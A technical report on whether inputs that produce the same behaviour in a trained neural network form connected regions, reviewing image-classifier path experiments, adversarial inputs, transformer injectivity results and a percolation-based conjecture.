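# Input space connectivity in neural language models: do inputs that produce similar behaviour form connected regions?

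## What does it mean for a language model's inputs to be connected?

Input space connectivity is a geometric property of a trained neural network. The inputs that produce a given behaviour in a fixed network are connected if one can get from any of them to any other in small steps without the behaviour changing on the way. Otherwise, they form separate regions, with inputs that produce different behaviour in between. A language model's inputs are prompts, the text it continues, so the question is whether all the prompts with the same effect form one region or several.

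Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a small step and what counts as the same behaviour. Both depend on how text enters the model. A program called the tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and Meta's Llama 3.1 has about 128,000. The model replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of d numbers learned in training, so a prompt of T tokens becomes T × d numbers. These pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer updates the vector at every position using the vectors at earlier positions. The vectors partway through are called the model's activations, or internal states. From the final state at the last position, the model computes a probability for every token in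 the vocabulary. One of these tokens is added to the prompt, and the process repeats.

### Regions, paths and barriers

Write f for the model, x for an input and y for the behaviour of interest. A loss function L(f(x), y) gives a number near zero when the output matches y and a larger number as the match gets worse. The behaviour region for y is then

R = { x : L(f(x), y) ≤ δ }

where δ is the tolerance, the amount by which the output may drift and still count as the same behaviour. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, raised the question in this form for image classifiers. Their loss was cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y. With their δ of 0.001, an input belongs to the region only if y gets a probability of at least 99.9%. A δ of 0.7 would let in anything that gives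 y roughly even odds.

A path between two inputs A and C is a continuous curve from one to the other. The region is connected if any two of its members have a path between them that never leaves it. If it is not, it splits into connected components, the largest pieces that do hang together. The barrier along a path is the highest loss on it. (Some papers subtract the loss at the endpoints first, which makes little difference when both endpoints have a loss near zero.)

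Infinitely many paths join A and C, so it helps to define a best one. *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the path whose highest loss, or barrier, is lowest. The paper studies network weights, but the definition also works for inputs. A and C lie in the same component when the barrier on the best path is no higher than δ. The paper also uses the fact that paths can be joined end to end. If one path links A to B and another links B to C, the barrier between A and C is no higher than the larger of those two paths' barriers. An experimenter can therefore link many inputs to one hub and skip searching for paths between the remaining pairs.

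A single path along which the model's behaviour stays similar is enough to prove that two inputs are connected, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that they are not, because no search covers all the curves in a space of thousands of dimensions.

Linear connectivity is the special case in which the straight line from A to C already stays inside the region. It is cheap to test and much more demanding, as a toy example shows. Suppose inputs had only two coordinates, u and v, and the loss were

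L(u, v) = (u² + v² − 1)² + 0.2v²

The loss is zero at A = (1, 0) and C = (−1, 0). It stays low around the circle through those points, with a hill of height 1 in the middle. Any path from A to C must cross the line u = 0, where the loss is at least 0.19, so when δ = 0.1 the region consists of two separate patches, one around A and one around C. When δ = 0.2, the patches join into a connected ring, but the straight line from A to C still leaves the region as it crosses the hill. The hole fills in only when δ reaches 1, and the straight line then stays inside the region.

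Raising the tolerance δ can merge separate pieces of the region, but it can't split a piece, because every input already in the region stays in. It can also add new pieces around inputs whose loss was slightly too high before. The number of pieces can therefore go up or down as δ grows, so a claim that a region is connected is meaningful only if it states δ.

### Three spaces to move in

The toy example used a continuous plane, but token space, the set of all token strings, is discrete. A path through it is a chain of strings in which each differs from the one before by a small edit that replaces, inserts or deletes one token. For example, "Name the capital of France" and "Which city is the French capital?" should both get the answer Paris. A chain of single-token edits between them passes through some ungrammatical hybrids, and the two prompts are connected only if the model answers Paris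 at every step of some such chain. Allowing larger edits, such as swapping a whole phrase, makes the chain easier to build, so whether two prompts are connected depends on the permitted edit size as well as on δ.

Embedding space has no gaps between inputs, because it contains every list of T × d numbers, whether or not any text corresponds to it. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models are Implicitly Continuous* that the embeddings of real tokens form only a finite set in this space, and that a transformer can process the vectors between them without modification. A path can therefore run continuously from one word's embedding to another's through vectors that match no token.

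A result about connectivity in one of these spaces does not settle the question in the other. Two prompts may be joined by a smooth behaviour-preserving path through vectors that are not text, even if no chain of edits between them preserves the behaviour. Two neighbouring strings may also both produce the answer "Paris" while the straight line between their embeddings passes through vectors that produce a different answer. An edit chain can connect a five-token prompt to a seven-token prompt by inserting two tokens, but their embeddings have different numbers of coordinates, so no continuous curve joins them unless the experimenter first pads the shorter prompt.

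Activation space is also continuous. The experimenter picks a layer, treats the internal state at that layer as the input, and takes f to be the rest of the network. Because the layers are continuous functions, they map any path in embedding space to a path in activation space, but they usually bend straight lines, so linear connectivity can appear or vanish from one layer to the next. As in embedding space, most points don't correspond to any prompt. We may therefore learn something about the later layers from a connected region of activations, but little about prompts.

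### What counts as the same behaviour

The definition also depends on what y stands for. The narrowest choice is the next token, with the loss given above. If y is a whole answer, its loss is usually the sum of its tokens' losses, each computed given the earlier part of the answer. A model that gives every token of a 100-token answer a probability of 99% gives the whole answer a probability of only about 37%. A tolerance suited to single tokens would therefore exclude nearly every input if applied to whole answers.

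A behaviour can also be defined coarsely, for example as whether the model refuses a request or complies. A refusal can be worded in thousands of ways, so the loss must be based on a score that counts them all as refusals. The refusal region is then the union of the regions for each wording. This union may be connected even when the region for each wording is not, because the region for one wording can join separate parts of the region for another. Whether inputs are connected therefore depends on the model, the space, the behaviour and the tolerance.

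### Why exact sameness will not do

For real text, δ must be greater than zero. If it were zero, two inputs would count as the same only if the model treated them identically. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformer language models are injective with probability one, meaning that different prompts always produce different final internal states at the last position.

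The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the kind described above, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Their components must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness in which the function equals a power series near every point. The starting weights (the numbers that training adjusts) must be drawn at random from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must take a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

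The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw of the weights has probability zero of hitting. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different final states. Since there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, randomly drawn weights give different final states for every pair with probability one. Training preserves this because a gradient step cannot map a region of weights with positive volume onto a set of measure zero.

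Exceptions are easy to build by hand. For example, a model can't distinguish two tokens that have been given the same embedding. But exceptions seem not to arise by accident. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the states for 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two within one millionth of each other, their threshold for calling two states equal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last.

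In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) notes that the formal argument does not quite cover networks with ReLU units, which have a kink at zero, or training with clipped gradients or low precision. In his similar tests on Llama-3 and Qwen models, no two prompts shared an internal state at full precision or when he rounded the states to 8 bits, but a few did at 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues had found no shared states in 4-bit models, but they had rounded the weights, which produces a slightly different model, whereas rounding the states merges neighbouring states directly. The tests support the theorem but cannot replace it, because even 100,000 prompts are a tiny fraction of those possible. GPT-2's vocabulary alone allows 2.5 billion prompts of two tokens.

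If "same behaviour" means "same internal state", every behaviour region in token space contains exactly one prompt and is trivially connected. Comparing output probabilities would not help much, since the model computes them from that state and they will usually differ too, if only in a distant decimal place. Different prompts can still get the same answer, because two distinct states can be close enough to yield the same word. A tolerance measures this closeness. A rule such as "the most likely next token is Paris" also contains a tolerance, because it ignores the exact probabilities.

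However, injectivity holds only for the prompts, not for the continuous space around them. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) stresses that transformers contain many steps that are not one-to-one, and that transformers are invertible only when their inputs are restricted. The number of dimensions also rules out injectivity in the continuous space. A prompt of T tokens has T × d coordinates there, while the final state has only d, and any continuous function from more dimensions to fewer must send some different inputs to the same output. So even an exact-match region can contain many points in embedding space.

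### Moving the weights and moving the input

The idea of looking for low-loss paths came from the study of weights. Draxler and colleagues found paths between separately trained image networks along which the loss stayed almost flat. This contradicted a common picture before 2018, in which training ended in one of many isolated valleys separated by high loss. They conjectured that all weights below a certain low loss form a single connected component. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) independently found such paths in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*. They trained the same network twice from different random starts and looked for a path between the two sets of weights. For VGG-16, an image network, on a dataset with ten classes, the test error reached 90% halfway along the straight line, no better than guessing. A path with a single bend kept the error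 nearly constant. This is like the ring in the toy example, but in a space of millions of dimensions. The phenomenon became known as mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a well-trained set of weights.

Linear mode connectivity took longer to show in transformers. One obstacle is that a network's neurons can be reordered without changing what it computes, so two networks may look far apart only because their parts are in a different order. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, undid this reordering and several subtler symmetries before drawing a straight line between the networks. The barrier along the line fell from 1.69 to 0.00 for small image transformers, and from 4.35 to 0.41 for two small GPT-2-style language models, so some barrier remained in the language models. *BUMP* (2026) credits this work with the first linear mode connectivity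 in transformers. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) also found a remaining barrier on the straight line between aligned networks, and adding one bend to the path greatly reduced it.

Curved paths need no such alignment. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, built them for a wider range of networks, including a compact image transformer, by moving the weights layer by layer. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, did the same for an image generator and for a model that matches images with captions. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, conjecture that the whole low-loss region of a small transformer that does modular addition is connected, based on ten successful path searches. These searches make the conjecture plausible but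 cannot rule out a separate piece that training never reaches. Theorists already know of finite-width networks whose zero-loss weights form separate pieces.

In all of this work, the data are fixed and the weights vary. Every point on the path is a different model, and its loss is an average over a whole dataset. Vrabel and colleagues instead froze the model and varied the input, so that every point on the path is a single input with its own loss. The definition of a connected region is almost the same, but the findings about weights don't carry over to inputs. Reordering neurons explains part of what happens among weights and has no obvious counterpart among prompts. Text is also discrete, with gaps between one string and another, while weights can vary continuously. This difference did not arise for Vrabel and colleagues because they worked with images, where every point on the straight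 line between two pictures is itself a picture. They suspected that the connectivity they found came from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces more than from training.

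## What have experiments on image models found?

Image classifiers are the easiest models to test for connectivity, because any blend of two pictures is also a valid input. A 224 × 224 colour picture is a list of 150,528 numbers, and the network outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Most experiments use ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, or CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and smaller pictures (32 × 32). Researchers who searched for paths between images of the same class report finding one every time, but they used quite different tolerances. Some require only that the predicted class stays the same, while others require the loss to stay near zero.

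### Early searches for paths

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) asked whether a network gives each class one large region or many small ones. Their program takes two images with the same predicted class and checks the midpoint of the straight line between them. If the network puts the midpoint in another class, the program changes it as little as possible to restore the original class. It then samples points along the two halves of the path. If any point has the wrong class, it repeats the procedure on each half. The resulting path is a chain of straight segments.

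They ran the program on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, with 1,000 pairs of images in each of three conditions. In the first, both images were ordinary photographs that the network put in the same class. In the second, one image was an ordinary photograph and the other was an adversarial input, a photograph of something else altered slightly so that the network put it in the same class as the first. The third was like the second, except that the altered image started as random noise. The program found a path between the images in every pair, and the paths were nearly straight.

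The straight line between two ordinary photographs of the same class stayed in that class about 80% of the time. Mixtures of five or more photographs from the class usually fell outside it. A convex region would contain all of these lines and mixtures, so the regions are not convex, even if they are connected.

Fawzi and colleagues also suggested why the straight line works so often. In two small networks trained on CIFAR-10, they identified the 200 directions in which the boundary between classes curves most sharply, and found that noise in these directions changes the predicted class far more easily than other noise. About 60% of the length of an adversarial alteration lay in these directions, compared with 25% for a random alteration and 10% for the difference between two photographs. The straight line between two photographs therefore mostly avoids the directions to which the network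 is most sensitive.

Gu and Borovykh (2023), in *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, repeated the search inside the network as well as among its inputs. They used ResNet-50, a deeper network, on CIFAR-10, and looked for the best path in the sense of Draxler and colleagues, the one with the lowest barrier. Their method begins with a string of points along the straight line. Each point moves towards lower loss, while simulated springs between neighbours keep the points spread out. They tested 25 pairs in each space:

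| Space | Straight line stays in class | Only a curved path found | No path found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| First hidden layer | 14 | 11 | 0 |
| Last hidden layer | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The pixel result, 76% straight, is close to the 80% in CaffeNet. The perfect score at the last hidden layer tells us little, because ResNet-50 computes its class scores from that layer by a linear formula. If one class has the highest score at both ends of a straight line, it has the highest score all the way along, so any pair that the network classifies correctly would pass. The other two rows have no such guarantee, and they show that straight lines can become less reliable between the pixels and the first hidden layer. Gu and Borovykh say that it would take more experiments to decide whether disconnected pieces exist.

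### Images that look like another class

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues studied how far a region extends beyond the images that people would put in it (*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, 2023). They started with a source image, such as a goose, and changed it towards a target image from another class, such as a Scottish terrier, while keeping the network's confidence in "goose" almost constant.

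At each step, their algorithm takes the direction from the current image to the target and removes the part that lies along the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. The loss hardly changes along the remaining direction, at least over a short distance. The algorithm takes a step that way and adds a small correction to undo any drop in confidence. It stops if confidence falls too far below its starting value. An image with d numbers has d − 1 independent directions at right angles to the gradient, so the algorithm can nearly always move closer to the target.

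For about 1,000 ImageNet source photographs, each paired with five targets, the final images were almost indistinguishable from the targets. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the typical pixel difference was 0.8% of the brightness range. The network still assigned these images to the source's class. For example, it classified an image that looked like a terrier as a goose.

The algorithm's path bends, but the straight line from the source to the final image also stayed inside the region. Average confidence along these lines was 96%, compared with 99% at the source. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the pattern as star-like, with the source at the centre and arms reaching towards images of other classes. Any two arms are connected through the centre, but confidence is less consistent in the space between them. Average confidence was 56% across triangles with the source at one corner and two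 final images at the others. It rose to 83% in a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial alterations, although that network was less confident about the source images to begin with. The training had apparently extended the region into much of the space between the arms.

The star does not cover the whole region. Balasubramanian and colleagues also used a standard method to make adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly so that the model assigns them a chosen class. They then drew straight lines from these inputs to real images of that class. Across 1,000 pairs, the median confidence in that class was high at both ends and fell almost to zero between them. Fawzi and colleagues had connected inputs of this kind to real photographs, but they allowed the path to bend.

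### Going around the worst point

All three of these studies predate the work of Vrabel and colleagues, who demanded a much stricter tolerance. Their main experiments used GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, and the Vrabel and colleagues procedure, in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025, has four steps:

1. Choose two photographs A and C of the same class, each with a loss of around 0.0001 or less, which means that the network gives the class a probability of about 99.99%.
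2. Compute the loss at 1,000 evenly spaced blends of A and C, and call the worst one B.
3. Adjust the pixels of B by gradient descent until the loss is low again, and call the result B′. One penalty keeps B′ close to B, and another discourages sharp differences between neighbouring pixels.
4. Draw straight lines from A to B′ and from B′ to C, and check the loss at 500 points along them. If it exceeds the tolerance δ = 0.001 anywhere, repeat the procedure on the segment where it does.

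In step 3, the search stays in the hyperplane through B at right angles to the line AC, so that

(B′ − B) · (C − A) = 0.

This restriction forces B′ to move sideways around the barrier. Otherwise, gradient descent could lower the loss just by moving B back towards A or C, which would leave the barrier in place.

The detour is small. In the paper's main example, two photographs of jackfruit, the largest pixel change between B and B′ was 1–5% of the brightest pixel in the original, and the two images look the same. A little algebra shows what happens along the rest of the path. The point a fraction t of the way from A to B′ is

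A + t(B′ − A) = A + t(B − A) + t(B′ − B).

The first two terms on the right are the ordinary blend of A and B, and the last is a faint fixed pattern at strength t. The new path is the original crossfade plus this pattern, which fades in towards B′ and out towards C. In the jackfruit example, adding the pattern was enough to keep the loss below 0.001 along the whole path.

In their 2024 preprint, Vrabel and colleagues showed example paths only for GoogLeNet and ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. In the published paper, they added an image transformer and two simpler networks, with similar results. The preprint attributed approximate linear connectivity to trained networks, but the published paper more cautiously describes simple paths that deviate only slightly from straight lines.

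For more recent image transformers, which have more elaborate training, the lowest loss that Vrabel and colleagues saw on a validation photograph (one held out of training) was about 0.05, or a probability of 95%. None of the photographs they examined was therefore in the region at δ = 0.001. In what they call non-extensive experiments, they could still connect the photographs at a higher loss, but the paths typically needed three or more segments. By contrast, some pairs of images in the two simple networks had no barrier on the straight line between them. Vrabel and colleagues suspect that these networks had memorised images that appear in both the training and test sets of CIFAR-10.

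### Barriers between real and adversarial images

Adversarial inputs were harder to connect. In one example, Vrabel and colleagues altered a photograph of a revolver until GoogLeNet classified it as a golf ball, then looked for a path from it to an image of a real golf ball. After one round of the procedure, the barriers on both new segments were smaller but still well above the tolerance. Further rounds removed them but made the path more complicated.

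To see whether this was typical, they measured barriers along straight lines between the inputs in 5,000 pairs of real photographs, five from each ImageNet class, and 5,000 pairs of a real photograph and an adversarial input. They started with seven pairs per class and dropped the two whose endpoints differed most in loss. The "gap" is the barrier minus the higher of the two endpoint losses.

| Pair | Barrier, mean | Barrier, median | Gap, mean | Gap, median |
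|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real–real | 2.27 | 1.79 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Real–adversarial | 5.82 | 5.99 | 5.19 | 5.30 |

A loss of 1.79 means the network gives the class a probability of 17%, which can still be the highest among 1,000 classes. A loss of 5.99 means a probability of 0.25%, not far above the 0.1% of a random guess. Straight lines between real photographs can therefore keep the same predicted class, as they usually did for Fawzi and colleagues, and still go far outside the region at δ = 0.001.

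Many of the photographs were already outside that region. Subtracting the mean gap from the mean barrier gives a mean loss of 1.27 at the worse endpoint of the real pairs, which corresponds to a probability of 28%. The gap is therefore the fairer comparison, and it separates the two kinds of pair even more clearly than the barrier does. These statistics cover only straight lines. Vrabel and colleagues say they always found a low-loss path for the examples they tested, but they do not say how many they tested, and they did not run the path search on the 10,000 pairs.

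Vrabel and colleagues suggest that adversarial inputs have higher barriers because they started out as images of another class and so lie closer to the edge of the region. A simpler possible explanation is that the network may classify the images partway along the path as a revolver. Halfway between the golf ball and the altered revolver, the picture contains half a revolver and only half of the alteration that disguised it. The real pairs have no such mismatch, since both photographs show the same kind of object.

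The mismatch cannot be the whole explanation, though. The goose that looks like a terrier is equally mismatched, yet confidence stays high along the straight line back to the real goose. That result comes from a different network, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that the barrier depends on how an adversarial input is made as well as on how it looks. This matters for Vrabel and colleagues' method of detecting attacks, which is based on barrier height.

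### Synthetic images and untrained networks

Photographs are a tiny and unusual part of the space of possible inputs, so Vrabel and colleagues also made inputs by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until GoogLeNet assigned "golf ball" a probability close to 1. One image partly resembled golf balls. They deliberately made another that looked like fine-grained noise, with no recognisable object. Both had practically zero loss. After one round of the procedure, the path between them had no barriers almost down to numerical precision, so it was closer to barrier-free than the paths between photographs.

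This experiment is in the main text of the preprint and in an appendix of the published version. It covers only one pair, but it shows that a path does not need recognisable objects at both ends. The "golf ball" region contains inputs that no person would call golf balls, and at least some of them are in the same component as inputs that do look like golf balls.

Vrabel and colleagues next took an untrained ResNet-18, with random weights, and again adjusted noise until the network was confident of a class. The two inputs they produced each had a loss below 0.0005. The straight line between them had a barrier, and so did the two segments after one round. A second round produced a path of four straight segments with a loss below 0.001 everywhere. On their conference poster, they add that untrained networks often need extra rounds. They also tried an untrained GoogLeNet, but the adjustment did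 not converge, probably because its inputs are much larger.

Training cannot have connected these two inputs, because the network had random weights. Vrabel and colleagues took this as support for their conjecture that connectivity comes from high-dimensional geometry. Training does seem to make the paths simpler. When they followed 50 pairs of synthetic inputs through training, the average barrier on the straight line between the inputs fell early on and then levelled off, while the barriers began to vary more from pair to pair.

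Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, found a similar contrast with a more demanding test, which checks whether a region has holes. The ring in the toy example is connected, but a loop around it cannot shrink to a point without crossing the hill in the middle. A connected region is called simply connected if every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the region. In such a region, any path between two inputs can slide continuously into any other path between them.

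For each test, Swaminathan and Akgün joined four images of one predicted class into a loop with the path-finding method of Fawzi and colleagues. They then tried to stretch a surface across the loop, dividing it into ever smaller patches and correcting any corner that fell in another class. They accepted the surface when every patch either passed a grid of checks or was smaller than half a brightness level per pixel. They accepted a surface for all 6,000 loops in six ImageNet classifiers. As a check, they ran the method on an artificial region with a known hole, and it correctly failed to fill loops around holes at least as large as the method's resolution.

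On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, trained networks passed on all 2,000 loops and untrained ones on 877 of 1,520. The other 643 were unresolved, which may mean that the region has holes or only that the search ran out of steps. Untrained networks put nearly every image in the same class, so Swaminathan and Akgün subtracted the average score of each class to spread the predictions out, which slightly changes the classifier. Even so, the first rough surface had the right class at only 7% of its points in untrained networks, compared with 82% in trained ones.

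### From tested pairs to whole regions

A path between two inputs shows only that those two inputs are connected. How well the successful searches generalize to the rest of a region depends on how many pairs the researchers tested and how they chose them.

If every class had a separate piece containing a share p of its photographs, a random pair would have one photograph in that piece and one outside it with probability 2p(1 − p). For p = 1%, this is about 2%, and the chance that 1,000 random pairs would include no such pair is around two in a billion. The result of Fawzi and colleagues on ordinary photographs therefore makes separate pieces of that size very unlikely in CaffeNet. Gu and Borovykh tested only 25 pairs, which would include no such pair 61% of the time, so their result is compatible with pieces of that size. If the piece held 0.1% of the photographs, even 1,000 pairs would miss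 it about one time in seven.

Swaminathan and Akgün provide more evidence, since the sides of their 6,000 loops amount to 24,000 same-class paths. But they used the first four suitable images in each class, not a random sample, and they completed 61 of the loops only later, by substituting other images or rerunning a missing result.

This arithmetic applies only to pieces that contain photographs. Every class could also contain an isolated pocket of strange inputs, and sampling photographs would not reveal it. The experiments with adversarial and synthetic inputs partly check for such pockets, but they reach only the inputs that gradient-based searches tend to find.

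The path-finding studies also lack a control like the one Swaminathan and Akgün used for holes. None of them tested whether the path search fails, as it should, on a region known to consist of separate pieces. The programs also check only a finite number of points on each path, so a narrow strip of another class could lie between two checked points. That seems unlikely to explain thousands of successes, but it means the paths don't prove that the regions are connected.

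Two papers that examine straight lines between images seem at first to contradict the findings above. *Neural Expansion* (2026) follows lines from training images to test images of the same class. Some lines stay in that class throughout, while others cross several classes, and the paper describes the decision regions as fragmented. *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides lines between random training images into stretches that each stay in one class, and counts them. Networks with fewer stretches had a smaller difference between training and test error, with a correlation of 0.98 within each type of network.

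These counts measure a real property of a network, but they cannot show that a region is disconnected. Li and colleagues point out that two points can be connected in the full space and disconnected in a slice through it, as in the toy ring. Fragments on a line are therefore evidence only against linear connectivity.

A more serious worry is that the paths may pass through adversarial inputs. Vrabel and colleagues acknowledge that turning B into B′ resembles making such inputs, since both use gradient descent to find a small alteration that produces a chosen class. The midpoint correction of Fawzi and colleagues does much the same. Image classifiers are so easy to fool that such an alteration exists for almost any picture, so the searches may succeed because one can push a network into any class from anywhere.

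The paths are still valid, because artificial inputs belong to a behaviour region too. But the existence of B′ does not guarantee a path within the region, because the segments on either side of B′ contain only part of the corrective pattern and must also stay inside, which they initially failed to do for the altered revolver. The objection does limit what we can learn from connectivity about the network's concept of a jackfruit or a golf ball. If a picture of a goose connects to a picture of a terrier without any drop in confidence, the region is connected partly because it includes so many inputs that do not belong there.

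All of these experiments used images. Vrabel and colleagues say they did not test other types of data, and that their method needs inputs that can vary continuously, down to the limits of numerical precision. The method would need technical adjustments to work on language models that use tokens, because the blends in step 2 and the adjusted input in step 3 would almost never be real text.

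## Why might such regions be connected at all?

The path searches on image models nearly always succeeded. Perhaps they could hardly have failed, because the input space has thousands of dimensions and a piece of a region is isolated only if it is closed off in every direction. Vrabel and colleagues turn this intuition into a conjecture using percolation theory, a branch of physics and probability first developed to describe porous materials. They acknowledge a gap in their argument. Mathematicians have proved a version of the conjecture for strings of symbols, which include prompts, but only for behaviours distributed at random among the strings.

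### The percolation argument

In a grid where each cell is occupied independently with probability p, occupied cells that touch form clusters. The clusters are small and scattered when p is small, but one very large cluster suddenly appears as p passes a critical value. This value is about 0.59 on a two-dimensional square grid. It falls roughly as 1/d as the number of dimensions d grows, because each cell has more neighbours through which a cluster can spread.

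The conjecture concerns a network with random, untrained weights and a single output between 0 and 1. Choose two inputs without looking at the weights, and suppose that their outputs differ by no more than some small amount δ′, which is less than the tolerance δ. Vrabel and colleagues conjecture that a path within the tolerance joins the two inputs with probability

1 − O(e^(−cd)),

where d is the number of input coordinates and c is of the order of δ. The chance that no path exists would therefore shrink exponentially as the dimension grows. The conjecture covers a wide class of networks, including those with the attention layers used in transformers, as long as the input is continuous.

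The proof sketch has four steps:

1. Show that the network is Lipschitz continuous, which means that there is a constant M such that moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most Mr. This holds because each layer stretches distances by no more than a fixed factor.
2. Divide the input space into cubes with sides of length ε/√d. The diagonal of such a cube is ε, so the output varies by at most Mε inside it, and a small enough ε makes this negligible.
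3. Label each cube with an interval that contains all its outputs, chosen from [0, δ], [δ/2, 3δ/2], [δ, 2δ] and so on. If the outputs of two inputs are close enough, their cubes share a label, and any chain of touching cubes with that label contains a path within the tolerance.
4. Treat the labels as independent random draws, in which each interval has a probability p of about δ. Cubes with the right label then play the part of occupied cells.

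To finish the argument, let P be the probability that a cube with the right label belongs to the giant cluster. A given neighbour connects it to that cluster with probability pP, since the neighbour must have the right label and belong to the cluster itself. The cube is left out only if all its neighbours fail to connect it. Vrabel and colleagues count d neighbours, which gives

1 − P = (1 − pP)^d ≈ e^(−dpP).

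Writing q for dp, the average number of neighbours with the right label, this becomes

P = 1 − e^(−qP).

(A cube in d dimensions actually shares faces with 2d others, but the factor of two does not affect the argument.) The calculation is a mean-field approximation, which ignores cases where two routes out of a cube meet again. Such loops matter little in high dimensions.

P = 0 always solves the equation. A second, positive solution appears when q exceeds 1 and rises quickly, to about 80% at q = 2 and 99.3% at q = 5. For large q, it falls short of 100% by about e^(−q), which is where the exponential in the conjecture comes from.

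If p = 0.001, a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, gives q ≈ 3, and about 94% of the correctly labelled cubes belong to the giant cluster. An ImageNet image has 150,528 numbers, so q ≈ 150 and the fraction of correctly labelled cubes outside the giant cluster is around 10⁻⁶⁵.

### Smooth functions do not have random labels

Vrabel and colleagues call their claim a conjecture because step 4 is unrealistic. Even in an untrained network, nearby inputs produce strongly correlated outputs.

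Step 4 contradicts step 1, which is a more serious problem than a rough approximation. If the labels were independent and p were 0.001, two touching cubes would rarely share a given label, and the output could jump from 0.1 to 0.9 across the face between them. The Lipschitz bound rules out such jumps. Smaller cubes make the contradiction worse, because neighbouring labels then agree more often. The percolation calculation doesn't reflect this, since it depends only on p and d, which stay the same.

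They reply that the correlations are positive, so assuming independence should only underestimate the connectivity. This is partly right, because positive correlation makes it more likely that all the cubes in any one chain have the right label. But a connection needs only one successful chain among many, and correlation also makes the chains succeed and fail together, which could make a connection less likely. It is therefore not obvious whether correlation raises or lowers connectivity. Vrabel and colleagues cite a physics paper on a similar question, *Do Interactions Raise or Lower a Percolation Threshold?* (Bug, Safran and colleagues, 1985).

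Positive correlation need not lower the threshold. In a grid of independently labelled cubes, we can cut each cube into smaller ones, ten along each side, that inherit its label. Neighbouring small cubes then agree at least 90% of the time, but the regions are the same as before, so the threshold is unchanged.

A smooth loss can also have a disconnected region in any number of dimensions. The toy loss from the start of this report, with coordinates u and v, had two separate patches at δ = 0.1. If we add 10,000 coordinates that don't affect the loss, the region still has two pieces, because moving along the new coordinates doesn't help to cross u = 0. A random network differs from this example because its output depends on nearly all its inputs. But the example shows that a proof of connectivity must use something more specific about neural networks than continuity and a large d.

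Conversely, a region can be connected without any percolation. Suppose the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and squashes the result to a number between 0 and 1. The inputs with outputs in a given interval then form a slab between two parallel planes. A straight line between any two of these inputs stays inside the slab, regardless of the number of coordinates. The conjecture may therefore be true for many networks more because of their smoothness than because of the number of neighbouring cubes.

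The shape of the observed paths also suggests smoothness. If labels were independent and p = 0.001, a straight line through 100 cubes would stay in the region with probability 10⁻³⁰⁰, so a successful path would have to wind through the grid. The paths found in trained image models needed only a few straight segments.

The experiments also do not test the conjecture as stated, which covers inputs chosen independently of the weights and excludes outputs that the network rarely produces. Vrabel and colleagues connected inputs in an untrained network, but they had first used its gradients to adjust those inputs until the network gave one class a probability close to 1. Untrained classifiers probably rarely produce such confident outputs. The path between those inputs is therefore weaker evidence for the percolation argument than it first appears.

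### What training might add

The conjecture covers only untrained networks. Vrabel and colleagues appeal to implicit regularisation to explain why connectivity survives training and why the paths in trained networks are so simple. Implicit regularisation is the tendency of a training procedure to settle on simple functions even though nothing in the loss explicitly rewards simplicity. They propose that one kind of simplicity is keeping the output the same between similar inputs where possible. They offer three ideas about how this might work, and stress that all of them are speculative.

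One argument relies on a finding by Mulayoff and colleagues (2021) that, once training settles, the second derivative of the network with respect to its input is bounded, and that larger learning rates can tighten the bound. The second derivative measures how sharply the output bends. If it is at most κ along a line of length D, the output differs from a linear interpolation between its two end values by at most κD²/8, by a standard result in calculus. Two inputs with nearly the same output would therefore have a low barrier between them if κD² were small. But two photographs of jackfruit are usually far apart in pixel space, so κ would have to be very small to guarantee a low barrier.

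Another idea comes from the theory of infinitely wide networks, where a trained network's prediction behaves like a weighted average of the training labels, with more weight on the training inputs most similar to the current one. A blend of two jackfruit photographs is likely to be closer to those two than to photographs of anything else, so the average should still favour "jackfruit". This fits the finding that most straight lines between two photographs keep the predicted class, but it fits less well with Fawzi and colleagues' finding that mixtures of five or more photographs usually left the class.

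The last idea treats the output for a blend of two inputs as the sum of the outputs for a scaled-down copy of each, plus a remainder. If the outputs for both copies favour the same class and the remainder is small, the output for the blend will favour that class too, but nobody has yet shown that the remainder is small.

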